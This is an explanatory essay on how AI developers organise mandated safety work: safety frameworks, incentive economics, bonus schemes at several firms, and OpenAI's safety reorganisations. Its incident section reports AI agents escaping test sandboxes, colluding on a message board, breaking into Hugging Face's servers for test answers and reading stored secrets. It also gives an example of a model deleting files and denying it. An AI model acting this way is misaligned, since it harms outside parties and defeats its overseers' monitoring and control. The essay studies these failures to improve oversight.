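# How AI developers organise the safety work they are required to do

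## What mandated safety work is and who requires it

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make money by selling access to those models, but they also do a good deal of work that no customer ordered, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, monitoring their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) for misbehaviour, and reporting accidents. Mandated safety work is the part of this work that a policy, an agreement or a law requires, whether or not it brings in revenue.

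Some AI developers set out their safety duties in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The first dates from September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks item by item. All twelve companies promise some protection on released models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

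### The kinds of work

Mandated safety work falls into six kinds. OpenAI, which published detailed accounts of its internal arrangements after an accident in July 2026, offers an example of each.

- Dangerous-capability tests measure what harm a model could do, on its own or in the wrong hands. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company reported that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can discover unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems, and nobody has to direct it step by step.
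- Safeguards keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. OpenAI's commercial products include systems that automatically review and block risky actions, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.
- Monitoring of internal use covers models that staff train or work with before any customer sees them. In September 2026 a model in training got around a network restriction and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.
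- Security protects the machines, and above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Part of the job is now to keep models in as well as thieves out: OpenAI has cut the environments in which it trains frontier models off from the live internet, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November.
- Incident reporting tells outsiders what went wrong. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and promised a technical report, which it published five weeks later.
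- Alignment research tries to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. It counts as mandated when a company does it to meet a stated commitment. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is such a commitment. When the company revised it in October 2026, it conceded that current models do not yet fully live up to it and said that it was exploring new training methods, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported.

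### Self-imposed, negotiated and legal mandates

A self-imposed mandate is a requirement that a firm wrote for itself and can rewrite. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI commits not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a "Critical" model even during development. OpenAI announced one revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was rewriting the document again by August 2026. OpenAI could make these changes without any outsider's agreement. Punishment is also mostly internal, since the board can discipline managers and managers can discipline staff. Outside the firm, customers can leave and journalists can complain. A state can sometimes sue on the grounds that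 a company misled the public about its safety, as California does in the lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

A negotiated mandate is a requirement that a firm has accepted in an agreement or settlement with a government, whether or not it is legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. A more recent case is the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. Neither side can rewrite such an agreement alone. A company can usually withdraw from a voluntary agreement or fail to do what it promised, but a court can enforce a settlement with a regulator. The Seoul commitments carry no fine, and by the December 2025 count only twelve frameworks existed, although twenty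 companies had signed.

A legal mandate is a requirement set by statute or regulation and backed by penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for their frontier models. Only the legislature can change that requirement, and the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties when a developer violates it.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, legal requirements and a developer's own commitments overlap. The statute requires a framework, but the developer writes most of it, so the company keeps much of the power to decide what it promises, and the state can punish it for breaking those promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its obligations under this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework stays in force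 as the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law demands, which OpenAI can drop without asking anybody.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no route to the open internet, and switched off the usual product safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandboxes. Agents that should have worked separately shared findings on an improvised message board, and some searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for the test's answers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated the agents' behaviour, found around 1,200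 agents on the board and around 700 in the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI discovered the problem three days later, and only because the agents had by then attacked its own internal network, where unusual use of credentials triggered a security alert. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly the next day.

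OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their repairs happened to wipe the board, the tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another.

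OpenAI blamed partly the models' training and partly its own oversight. It had not extended the safeguards on its products to all internal evaluations. Its monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works already covered many training runs, but they were not running on these tests. It had also escalated early warnings poorly. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in the summary it published the same day.

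### Why this is a problem of organisation

OpenAI did not know about some of the software flaws that the agents used, and no way of organising its staff would have revealed them. The failures of oversight, however, were organisational. OpenAI already had the monitors and the product safeguards, but somebody had to decide to run them on internal tests, find the computing power, and make sure that what one team noticed in May reached the people in charge in July.

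Mandated safety work competes with products for resources. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models rather than train them) that it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not say how much of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute the monitoring uses overall. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company paused some training in the summer, moved staff to security and alignment, and acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". After the September breach, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for another 11 days. In the week after one restriction on Astra-class models,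 the processors allocated to them fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

The benefits of preventing accidents go largely to people outside the company. The intruders were on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the working of its products. Economists would call this an externality: a company spends too little on preventing a harm when others bear most of it. OpenAI did bear some of the harm, since the agents read 956 secrets stored on its own systems and state attorneys general then opened investigations. A developer therefore has some selfish reason to prevent accidents, but how strong that reason is depends a lot on whether anyone finds out about them.

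Successful safety work is harder to demonstrate than successful sales work because its result is that nothing happens. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight and based on a newer system, so it is better evidence that a monitor could have caught the incident than that the monitors in use at the time would have. If they had caught it, someone would have stopped a test, a few engineers would have worked through a weekend, and the monitoring team would have gone into the next budget meeting with a large bill and no disaster to justify it.

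### Where safety work also sells

Some safety work also earns money. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Vetting is a safeguard because it keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it is also the entry condition for a product tier aimed at professional security testers. I doubt anyone inside the company could cleanly split the cost of vetting between the two purposes, and the definition of mandated safety work doesn't require this split. Work counts as mandated if the company would have to do it even without the revenue.

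The July incident hints at what can happen to safety where a developer has no commercial reason to provide it. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software wrapper of the ordinary ChatGPT product than with the internal setup. The purpose of the test explains at least part of the gap, since testing a model's full ability requires removing some restraints. It doesn't explain the missing monitors, which could have run without interfering with the test. Still, commercial reasons don't account for all of OpenAI's safety work, because it had been monitoring most of its internal coding agents without any customer paying it to do so.

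### Reporting lines, cost centres and the three lines model

Two management terms help describe how a company handles this work. A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, appraise and can dismiss a member of staff. It matters because a tester whose manager is responsible for the launch date has to report problems to the person with the most to lose from a delay. A cost centre is a department that spends money but earns none. Safety teams are usually cost centres, so their budgets are hard to defend even in good years and are easily cut when the company does badly.

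The three lines model divides risk management duties among three groups. The operating teams do the work and manage the risks it creates. A separate risk function sets the rules and oversees those teams. Internal audit, which reports to the board, checks whether the controls of both work, and runs none of those controls itself. In a bank, these groups would be the traders, the risk department and the auditors. Many industries regard the model as best practice, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed it for AI companies because it could expose gaps in risk coverage and help a board oversee management.

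OpenAI's structure fits the model only loosely. The researchers who ran the July tests are clearly an operating team. The closest thing to a risk function in the Preparedness Framework is the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. But its members are leaders from across the company, and some may well run the teams whose work they review.

The model could have helped in July, since it is meant to find gaps like the unmonitored tests. A risk function with a list of every evaluation in progress, and of the monitors running on each, could have spotted the blank entries. The decision of 27 June would have been harder to prevent, because the staff on call saw an alarm and judged that the test could continue. A clearer division of duties would have changed that only if the decision had also needed the agreement of someone with no stake in finishing the test.

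## How managers are judged and paid

How a company judges and pays its managers largely determines whether they have a stake in finishing a safety test or in releasing a model on time. A release has a date and brings in revenue, both of which are easy to measure, but successful safety work produces few measurable results. A company that bases pay on measurable results will therefore tend to encourage managers to prioritise releases, even if it also wants safety.

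*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. It opens with a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and writing, and argued that a flat salary would do less damage. Teachers can also cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. The paper's model gives the conditions under which the opponents are right.

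### The multitask model

Suppose one manager divides effort between products (e₁) and safety (e₂). The company can't observe effort directly, but it observes a measure of each task, such as revenue for products and audit results for safety. Each measure equals the effort on that task plus random noise, with variance s₁² for products and s₂² for safety, so a large variance means a poor measure.

The company pays the manager a fixed salary and a bonus equal to β₁ times the product measure plus β₂ times the safety measure. The manager works on each task until the bonus from a little more effort would only just make up for the burden of that effort. The two tasks compete because an extra hour on safety is more burdensome the more the manager has already done on products.

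Higher bonus rates bring more effort, but they also make the manager's income depend more on luck. A manager who dislikes risk will want a higher salary in return, with a risk premium of ½r(β₁²s₁² + β₂²s₂²), where r measures the dislike of risk. The company wants the bonus rates that maximise the surplus, which is the value of the effort minus both its cost to the manager and the risk premium. The fixed salary determines only how the company and the manager share that surplus.

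The best rates are:

β = (I + r·C·S)⁻¹·b

Here β is the pair of bonus rates, and b is the pair of values the firm places on one more unit of each kind of effort. S is the diagonal matrix of the two variances. C is the matrix of second derivatives of the manager's effort cost. Its diagonal entries measure how quickly each task gets harder as the manager does more of it, and its other entries measure how strongly the tasks compete. I is the identity matrix.

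Without noise, the formula reduces to β = b, and the company pays the manager the full value of each unit of effort. Noise in a measure lowers the best bonus rate on that measure, and noise in the safety measure also lowers the best rate on products. A large product bonus draws the manager's effort away from safety, and the company can't cheaply offset this with a large safety bonus, because a bonus on a noisy measure depends mostly on luck. The company can therefore encourage safety work either by paying for it or by paying less for the work that competes with it.

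### A worked example

In this example, a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the firm, so b = (1, 1), and r = 1. The manager's effort costs ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂, where the last term means that more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The product measure is fairly precise, with a variance of 0.25, and the safety measure is imprecise, with a variance of 2.

The matrix C then has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1), and the formula becomes two equations:

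- 1.25β₁ + β₂ = 1
- 0.125β₁ + 3β₂ = 1

The solution is a bonus rate of about 0.55 for products and 0.31 for safety. The manager sets e₁ + ½e₂ equal to the product rate and ½e₁ + e₂ equal to the safety rate, which gives efforts of about 0.53 on products and 0.05 on safety. Safety is worth exactly as much to this firm as products, and the safety bonus is more than half the product bonus, yet the manager does about eleven times as much product work as safety work. At a product rate of 0.55, the manager does no safety work unless the safety rate exceeds about 0.28.

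If each task goes to a separate manager whose cost of effort is ½e², each rate is 1/(1 + variance), or 0.80 for products and 0.33 for safety, and each manager supplies effort equal to their rate. The safety rate is almost the same as before, but the company gets about seven times as much safety work because the safety manager can't earn a bonus by spending time on products instead.

The formula finds the best contract among those that get the manager to do some of both tasks, but Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that a firm may do better by giving up on one of them. If effort can't fall below zero, this company can raise its surplus from 0.29 to 0.40 by dropping the safety bonus, increasing the product rate to 0.80 and accepting no safety work. Getting a product manager to do even a little safety work requires a sizeable bonus on a bad measure, and the risk premium on that bonus costs more than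 the work is worth.

| Arrangement | Bonus rates (products, safety) | Efforts (products, safety) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager, both tasks | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.05 | 0.29 |
| One manager, safety dropped | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0 | 0.40 |
| One manager, both tasks, safety measured as well as products | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two managers, one task each | 0.80, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.33 | 0.57, before the second salary |

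If the company could measure safety as accurately as products, a manager responsible for both would split effort evenly between them, and the company would no longer gain by dropping safety. A firm that wants safety from its product managers should therefore probably spend money on measuring safety before spending it on safety bonuses.

A safety mandate strengthens the case for giving safety and product work to separate managers. Suppose a rule requires 0.33 units of safety effort, the amount the separate safety manager supplies. A company with one manager for both tasks can comply, but it has to pay a higher rate for safety (0.46) than for products (0.43). Product effort then falls to 0.26, and the surplus shrinks to 0.22. With two managers, the company can comply and keep product effort at 0.80.

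Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version of the result. In their model, two people should never share responsibility for the same task. The company should also give the tasks that are easier to measure to one person with strong bonuses, and the rest to someone else with weaker bonuses.

### What the example leaves out

Two managers produce a surplus of 0.57, while one manager who ignores safety produces 0.40. If the second manager's guaranteed pay is more than about 0.17, the firm does better by employing only one manager and dropping safety. This is one reason to expect small developers to have few safety staff, whatever their founders believe.

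Information can also get lost when a company splits product and safety work. The split creates another boundary like the one at OpenAI between the team that saw the agents' message board and the leaders who handled the outage. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't account for this, because they assume that the way a company assigns jobs doesn't change what it knows.

The example also leaves out harm to outsiders. The value of 1 that the firm places on safety covers only its own losses from an accident. If outsiders would lose the same amount, the right rate for the safety manager would be 0.67 instead of 0.33, and the manager would do twice as much safety work. The firm won't choose 0.67 on its own, whatever bonus formula it uses, because the formula is based on what the firm values. Fines and liability can change that by making the firm bear some of the outsiders' losses.

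The example also assumes that managers do nothing without a bonus, which is unfair to most people, especially those who choose safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom drop this assumption in much of their analysis. They suppose that people like working up to some limit and, on a fixed salary, will divide that work as the employer asks. If a task can't be measured but is essential, so that the rest of the job is worthless without it, the best bonus on the measurable task is zero, even for a manager who doesn't mind risk. They illustrate this with a homeowner who wants a contractor to work carefully and finish on time. A bonus for finishing on time would speed up the work at the expense of care. A rule that bars the release of an unsafe model makes safety essential in this sense, which is a reason to pay the people who run releases a flat salary, although the company would lose some drive on products.

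Restrictions are another substitute for bonuses. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can't measure performance well should forbid more of the activities that compete with the job, and they suggest that this explains a good deal of bureaucracy. An AI developer that can't reward managers for releasing models carefully may therefore need rules that prohibit careless releases.

The evidence comes from sales work and restaurants. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the model, an employed manager with a strong sales bonus would let things that are hard to value deteriorate, such as the restaurant's long-term condition. In the electronics industry, difficulty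 in measuring a salesperson's results was the best predictor that a company would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. These correlations, neither of which concerns safety, support the idea that poor measurement and weak bonuses go together, but they don't show how much safety work a given bonus would produce.

The model also suits work such as closing security holes quite well, but it is a poor fit for preventing once-in-a-decade disasters. It assumes that the noise in measured results follows a bell curve, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from steady effort. A manager who neglects the risk of a rare disaster will usually receive several good bonuses before anything happens.

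### How much weight safety gets in real bonuses

Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, is one of the few large technology companies that have publicly tied executive pay to a kind of safety, in its case cybersecurity. It announced the link in 2024, after a series of hacks got it into trouble with lawmakers. That June, Brad Smith, the company's president, told a US House committee that a third of the individual part of each top executive's bonus would depend only on cybersecurity.

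Microsoft first used security as a factor in executive pay in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to GeekWire. Fintool's *Judson Althoff* reports that half of one senior executive's cash bonus that year depended on financial results and half on operational performance, which covered security, products and customers, and culture. If Smith's figure of one third applied to the operational half, security was worth about a sixth of the bonus.

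Chief executive Satya Nadella scored 151.67 percent of target on his operational assessment, and Althoff scored 156.67 percent. Neither figure shows security separately, so either executive could have scored modestly on security and very well on everything else. Nadella's cash bonus rose to $9.56 million from $5.2 million the year before, but GeekWire notes that the earlier bonus was low because he had asked for a reduction. The increase is therefore a poor guide to how much Microsoft's security had improved.

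Microsoft has a commercial reason to pay for good security, because customers can leave if its security is bad. Its bonus scheme is evidence that a board can tie bonuses to a goal that is hard to measure, but it is weaker evidence that a board would do the same to prevent harm to people who don't do business with the company.

Boeing has published far more detail. It changed its bonus plan within weeks of January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Until then, financial results had determined 75 percent of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft business. Under the new plan, 60 percent depended on operational targets (Fortune, 2024), which the company limited to safety and quality.

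The measures included rework, employee injuries and "traveled work", meaning jobs finished later in the production line than planned. In the defence and services businesses, safety and quality counted for only 25 percent. Boeing also judged each top executive's individual performance partly on product safety, and could cut some long-term share awards if the company missed two safety milestones by the end of the year.

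For 2024, Boeing's commercial aircraft and defence businesses both scored 0 percent and services scored 56 percent, according to its *2025 Investor Update* (2025). The departing chief executive, David Calhoun, got no annual bonus. The safety measures only partly explain these results, because Boeing slowed production after the accident and then had a long strike, and both hurt the financial side of the score.

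For 2025, Boeing replaced the separate scores with a single one for the whole company. Financial results counted for 80 percent, and safety shared the remaining 20 percent with "execution" (progress on aircraft programmes and commitments to customers). A year after the accident, staff in commercial aircraft thus went from a bonus that was 60 percent safety and quality to one in which safety was some part of 20 percent. Boeing said it wanted to unite the workforce behind common goals. The board's pay committee gave no fixed weight to any single safety goal and judged the scorecard as a whole, according to Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

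The 2025 bonus paid out at 131 percent of target. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks the score down:

| Component | Points at target | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |

If safety and execution had scored zero, the bonus would still have paid 116 percent of target. Kelly Ortberg, the new chief executive, would have received about $3.48 million instead of $3.93 million. As a rough comparison, the 60/40 split that the commercial business used in 2024 would have reduced the payout on the same results to about 103 percent.

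Little can be learned about safety from the 15 points either. Boeing met its safety plan's milestones for the year, and its injury rate of 1.54 beat the target of 1.6. The shortfalls it listed were late certification of several 737 models and of aircraft seats, which count as execution. The safety results may well have been on target, then, while the combined score was below it. Combining the two is also awkward because certification is how a regulator checks that an aircraft is safe, and a manager can improve the execution half of the score by getting through it faster.

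Boeing told shareholders in its proxy statement that it had cut rework by 60 percent across its airplane programmes, while the investor update gives a 30 percent reduction for the 737 and 787. The two figures may cover different aircraft or start from different dates. A pay committee that uses such a measure has to decide before the year begins which version it will use.

Some of the strongest safety incentives at Boeing came from pay that was not tied to the safety score. Executives who had received performance shares in 2023 got nothing from them, because the company used up $11.8 billion in cash over three years against a target of generating $15.5 billion. Boeing attributes this largely to the production slowdown after the accident, the strike and troubled fixed-price programmes. Managers can therefore lose pay over an accident even when a long-term award measures only financial results,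 provided that the accident costs the company a lot of money. This works less well for newcomers such as Ortberg, who joined too late to hold any of those shares.

The Federal Aviation Administration also had leverage over Boeing that didn't depend on bonuses. Boeing had developed its six main production-health measures with the agency, and keeping them within agreed limits helped it win permission in late 2025 to build more 737s. Building more aircraft brings in more cash and revenue, so the safety measures that shared a fifth of the bonus formula also affected the other four fifths. This looks like the multitask model's use of restrictions in place of bonuses, with a regulator imposing the restriction. Boeing has kept the 80/20 structure for 2026.

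### Measuring the wrong thing

Giving safety a large weight in a bonus formula doesn't help if the measure tracks the wrong kind of safety. The drilling contractor Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Eleven workers died, nine of them Transocean employees, and the well leaked oil for months. The following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and paid its executives safety bonuses.

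Safety made up about a quarter of the bonus formula. Transocean measured it by recordable injuries per hour worked and by a second rate that accounted for how severe each incident could have been. Eleven deaths barely change an injury rate across a worldwide fleet working many millions of hours. According to press accounts at the time, executives received about two thirds of the maximum safety payment. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

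Transocean could report a good injury rate without falsifying anything, because the rate was a decent measure of slips, falls and crushed fingers, and the company may really have had fewer of them. Keeping a high-pressure well under control takes different work. In the terms of the multitask model, the company had three tasks (drilling, preventing common injuries and preventing blowouts) and paid for only the first two. The low noise of the injury rate made this worse, because a precise measure can support a strong bonus, and a strong bonus for preventing common injuries can draw more attention away from preventing blowouts.

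AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because they can count tests completed, alerts closed and harmful requests refused. A bonus based on response time would have had nothing to measure in OpenAI's July tests, where the relevant monitors were not running. A bonus for alarms handled could have rewarded the 27 June decision to let the test continue, since the staff on call did handle the alarm. A better measure for the July failure would be the share of running evaluations that have working monitors, checked by someone who doesn't run the evaluations.

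### Paying the people who check

The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 governs how banks pay staff in control functions, chiefly risk management, compliance and internal audit. Banks must pay these staff according to the objectives of their own functions and independently of the results of the business areas they control. For example, a risk officer who reviews a trading desk can earn a bonus for catching breaches of the desk's limits, but the bonus may not rise with the desk's profits.

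The directive also requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. Without this oversight, an executive who resented a risk officer's objections could cut the officer's bonus.

This rule resembles the two-manager version of the worked example. The person responsible for safety gets no product bonus, so their pay gives them no reason to put the product ahead of safety. But the rule doesn't solve the measurement problem. "The objectives of the function" could mean the number of reviews completed, and a bank that counts reviews will get many short ones. The rule also doesn't give the risk officer any authority. Banks with powerful risk officers tended to take less risk before the 2008 crisis, but those officers' power didn't come from a separate bonus formula alone.

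The rule could also make control staff too cautious. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem, in which people who own the asset they work with may use it too sparingly and spend too much time looking after it. A safety reviewer who loses nothing when a launch is delayed has little reason to hurry, or to tell a serious objection from a trivial one. A bank can limit this by scoring reviewers on speed and on whether their objections prove justified. But a needless delay becomes visible within days, and the people waiting for the launch will complain, whereas a mistaken approval may go unnoticed for years.

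Company shares create the larger gap. The directive separates control staff's pay from the results of the units they check, but large banks must pay part of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments, and a risk officer who holds shares still gains when the whole bank does well. One desk's results hardly affect the share price of a big bank with dozens of businesses, but when a company's value depends on its next model, that model's results largely determine the share price.

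### Equity, bonuses and promotion at AI developers

Much less is known about pay at the frontier developers than at Boeing. Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must disclose how they pay their top executives, but private companies generally don't have to. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2025. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, but Alphabet's disclosures cover the parent company's most senior people, not the managers who run evaluations in the laboratory. It is unclear whether any of the three gives safety a fixed weight in its managers' bonuses. Microsoft's security measure doesn't show whether they do, because protecting customers from hackers is a different job from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

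Developers promise accountability in their safety frameworks, but almost any pay scheme would be compatible with that promise, including one in which a manager who delays a release loses a bonus.

Equity (shares or rights to some of the company's value) is an important part of pay at these companies. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of equity at a company valuation of $500 billion. Such sales matter for incentives because staff can profit from a rising valuation long before anyone knows whether the models behind it were safe.

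In principle, equity has an advantage over bonuses because nobody has to measure safety. An employee with a share of the firm's value gains equally from a dollar earned and a dollar of damage avoided. In the worked example, a manager paid a single rate on the sum of the two measures would get a rate of about 0.37 and put about 0.25 units of effort into each task. The manager would do less product work than under the separate bonuses, but five times as much safety work.

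Paying staff in shares encourages safety only if the share price reflects safety. Buyers can see revenue growth, but they could hardly have known in June 2026 that some of OpenAI's internal tests ran without monitors. An employee who sells before an accident keeps the gain. The share price also reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. Boeing's failed performance shares avoid the problem of early sales because executives had to wait three years for them. From 2026, Boeing also makes its top executives hold some of their shares for two years after receiving them. A frontier developer could copy both features.

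Equity gives safety staff the kind of conflict of interest that the banking rule tries to prevent. A reviewer with a large stake gains from a successful launch and may lose by recommending a delay, even with a flat salary and no bonus. Holding no equity would remove the conflict, but at a company where equity makes up much of the pay, it would also make safety a badly paid career. A developer could instead pay safety staff the equivalent in cash, with the amount set independently of the launch. This is easier for a firm with large revenues than for one that pays in equity because it is short of cash.

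Equity can also discourage people from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat alone could still have kept people quiet, particularly those with most of their savings in the company.

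It is also unclear how these companies treat release deadlines when they judge managers. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 must have delayed someone's schedule. Such delays could be treated like late certification on Boeing's scorecard, which counted against the company's execution goals. A developer that scores managers on release dates has to decide whether a delay for safety counts as a miss. If it does, each manager is penalised for raising a problem, and a separate safety bonus has to be large enough to offset the penalty. The simplest remedy is to leave such delays out of the score, although managers might then blame safety for delays that have other causes.

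Boeing applies its company score to over 100,000 employees, and where staff also have individual scores, it gives more weight to how they behave than to what they achieve. But promotion probably matters more than bonuses for most of the people who make day-to-day decisions. An engineer judging an alarm during a test may not think about the annual bonus, but will probably remember what happened to the last colleague who stopped an expensive evaluation over a false alarm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether frontier developers promote engineers for stopping a test, or hold it against them when the alarm turns out to be false.

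## A separate safety department or safety staff inside research teams

A safety tester may work in a department whose head is responsible only for safety, or in the team building the model, under a manager who has to finish it. Some developers mix the two. The choice affects whether the developer rewards a tester for stopping a test, and how many people a worrying result must pass through before it reaches somebody who can act on it.

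### How a concern reaches a decision

Suppose a tester finds, three weeks before a planned release, that a new model sometimes deletes a user's files and then denies it.

In a separate safety department, a tester who finds a problem tells a team leader, who tells the head of safety, who tells the chief executive. Nobody on this path has to meet the release date, so the finding has a good chance of reaching the chief executive intact. But it may arrive too late, because the department may see a model only when the researchers hand it over, and by then the training choices that caused the problem can be months old and hard to undo. The department may never hear of some tests and training runs. The chief executive will also listen to the head of research, who knows the model better and wants to release it.

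A tester who works inside the model team can report a problem to the person who designed the training the same afternoon. Many problems will be fixed this way without a memo. But if the fix would delay the release, the tester has to raise the problem with the manager responsible for the release, who may decide that it is minor. Nobody outside the team then hears of it, and there may be no record that anyone raised it. Teams can also miss weak signs of a shared problem. If three teams each see a model make one odd deletion, each may dismiss it as a fluke.

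In the hybrid arrangement, the tester works in the model team but reports to a central head of safety. The tester can still get quick fixes from nearby colleagues, and can take a problem to the head of safety if the team's manager won't act. However, the manager and the head of safety may each assume that the other is dealing with the problem. Colleagues may also stop confiding in a tester they see as an inspector, or the tester may, after a year with the team, come to want the release as much as they do.

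Hybrid arrangements differ in how much power the central head of safety has. If the head only gives professional advice and the team's manager decides a tester's pay and promotion, the arrangement works much like placing the tester in the team with no central head.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI started 2023 with a single trust and safety division. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July, and the company replaced the division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely. Superalignment worked on aligning AI systems more intelligent than people. Preparedness assessed models for severe risks, initially cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

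At the start, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's compute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and distributed its work elsewhere in the company.

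Other staff left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people at most kinds of work) remained. He thought they were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. This is one former employee's count of a group with no official membership, so it is better evidence that the group shrank a lot than of exactly how much it shrank.

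In September 2024, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Gizmodo called it the apparent successor to Superalignment, though the two teams had different jobs. A month later Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team. Part of that team's work went to the new chief economist, but Brundage did not specify where the remaining staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. He resigned that July.

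The largest change came in the same month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

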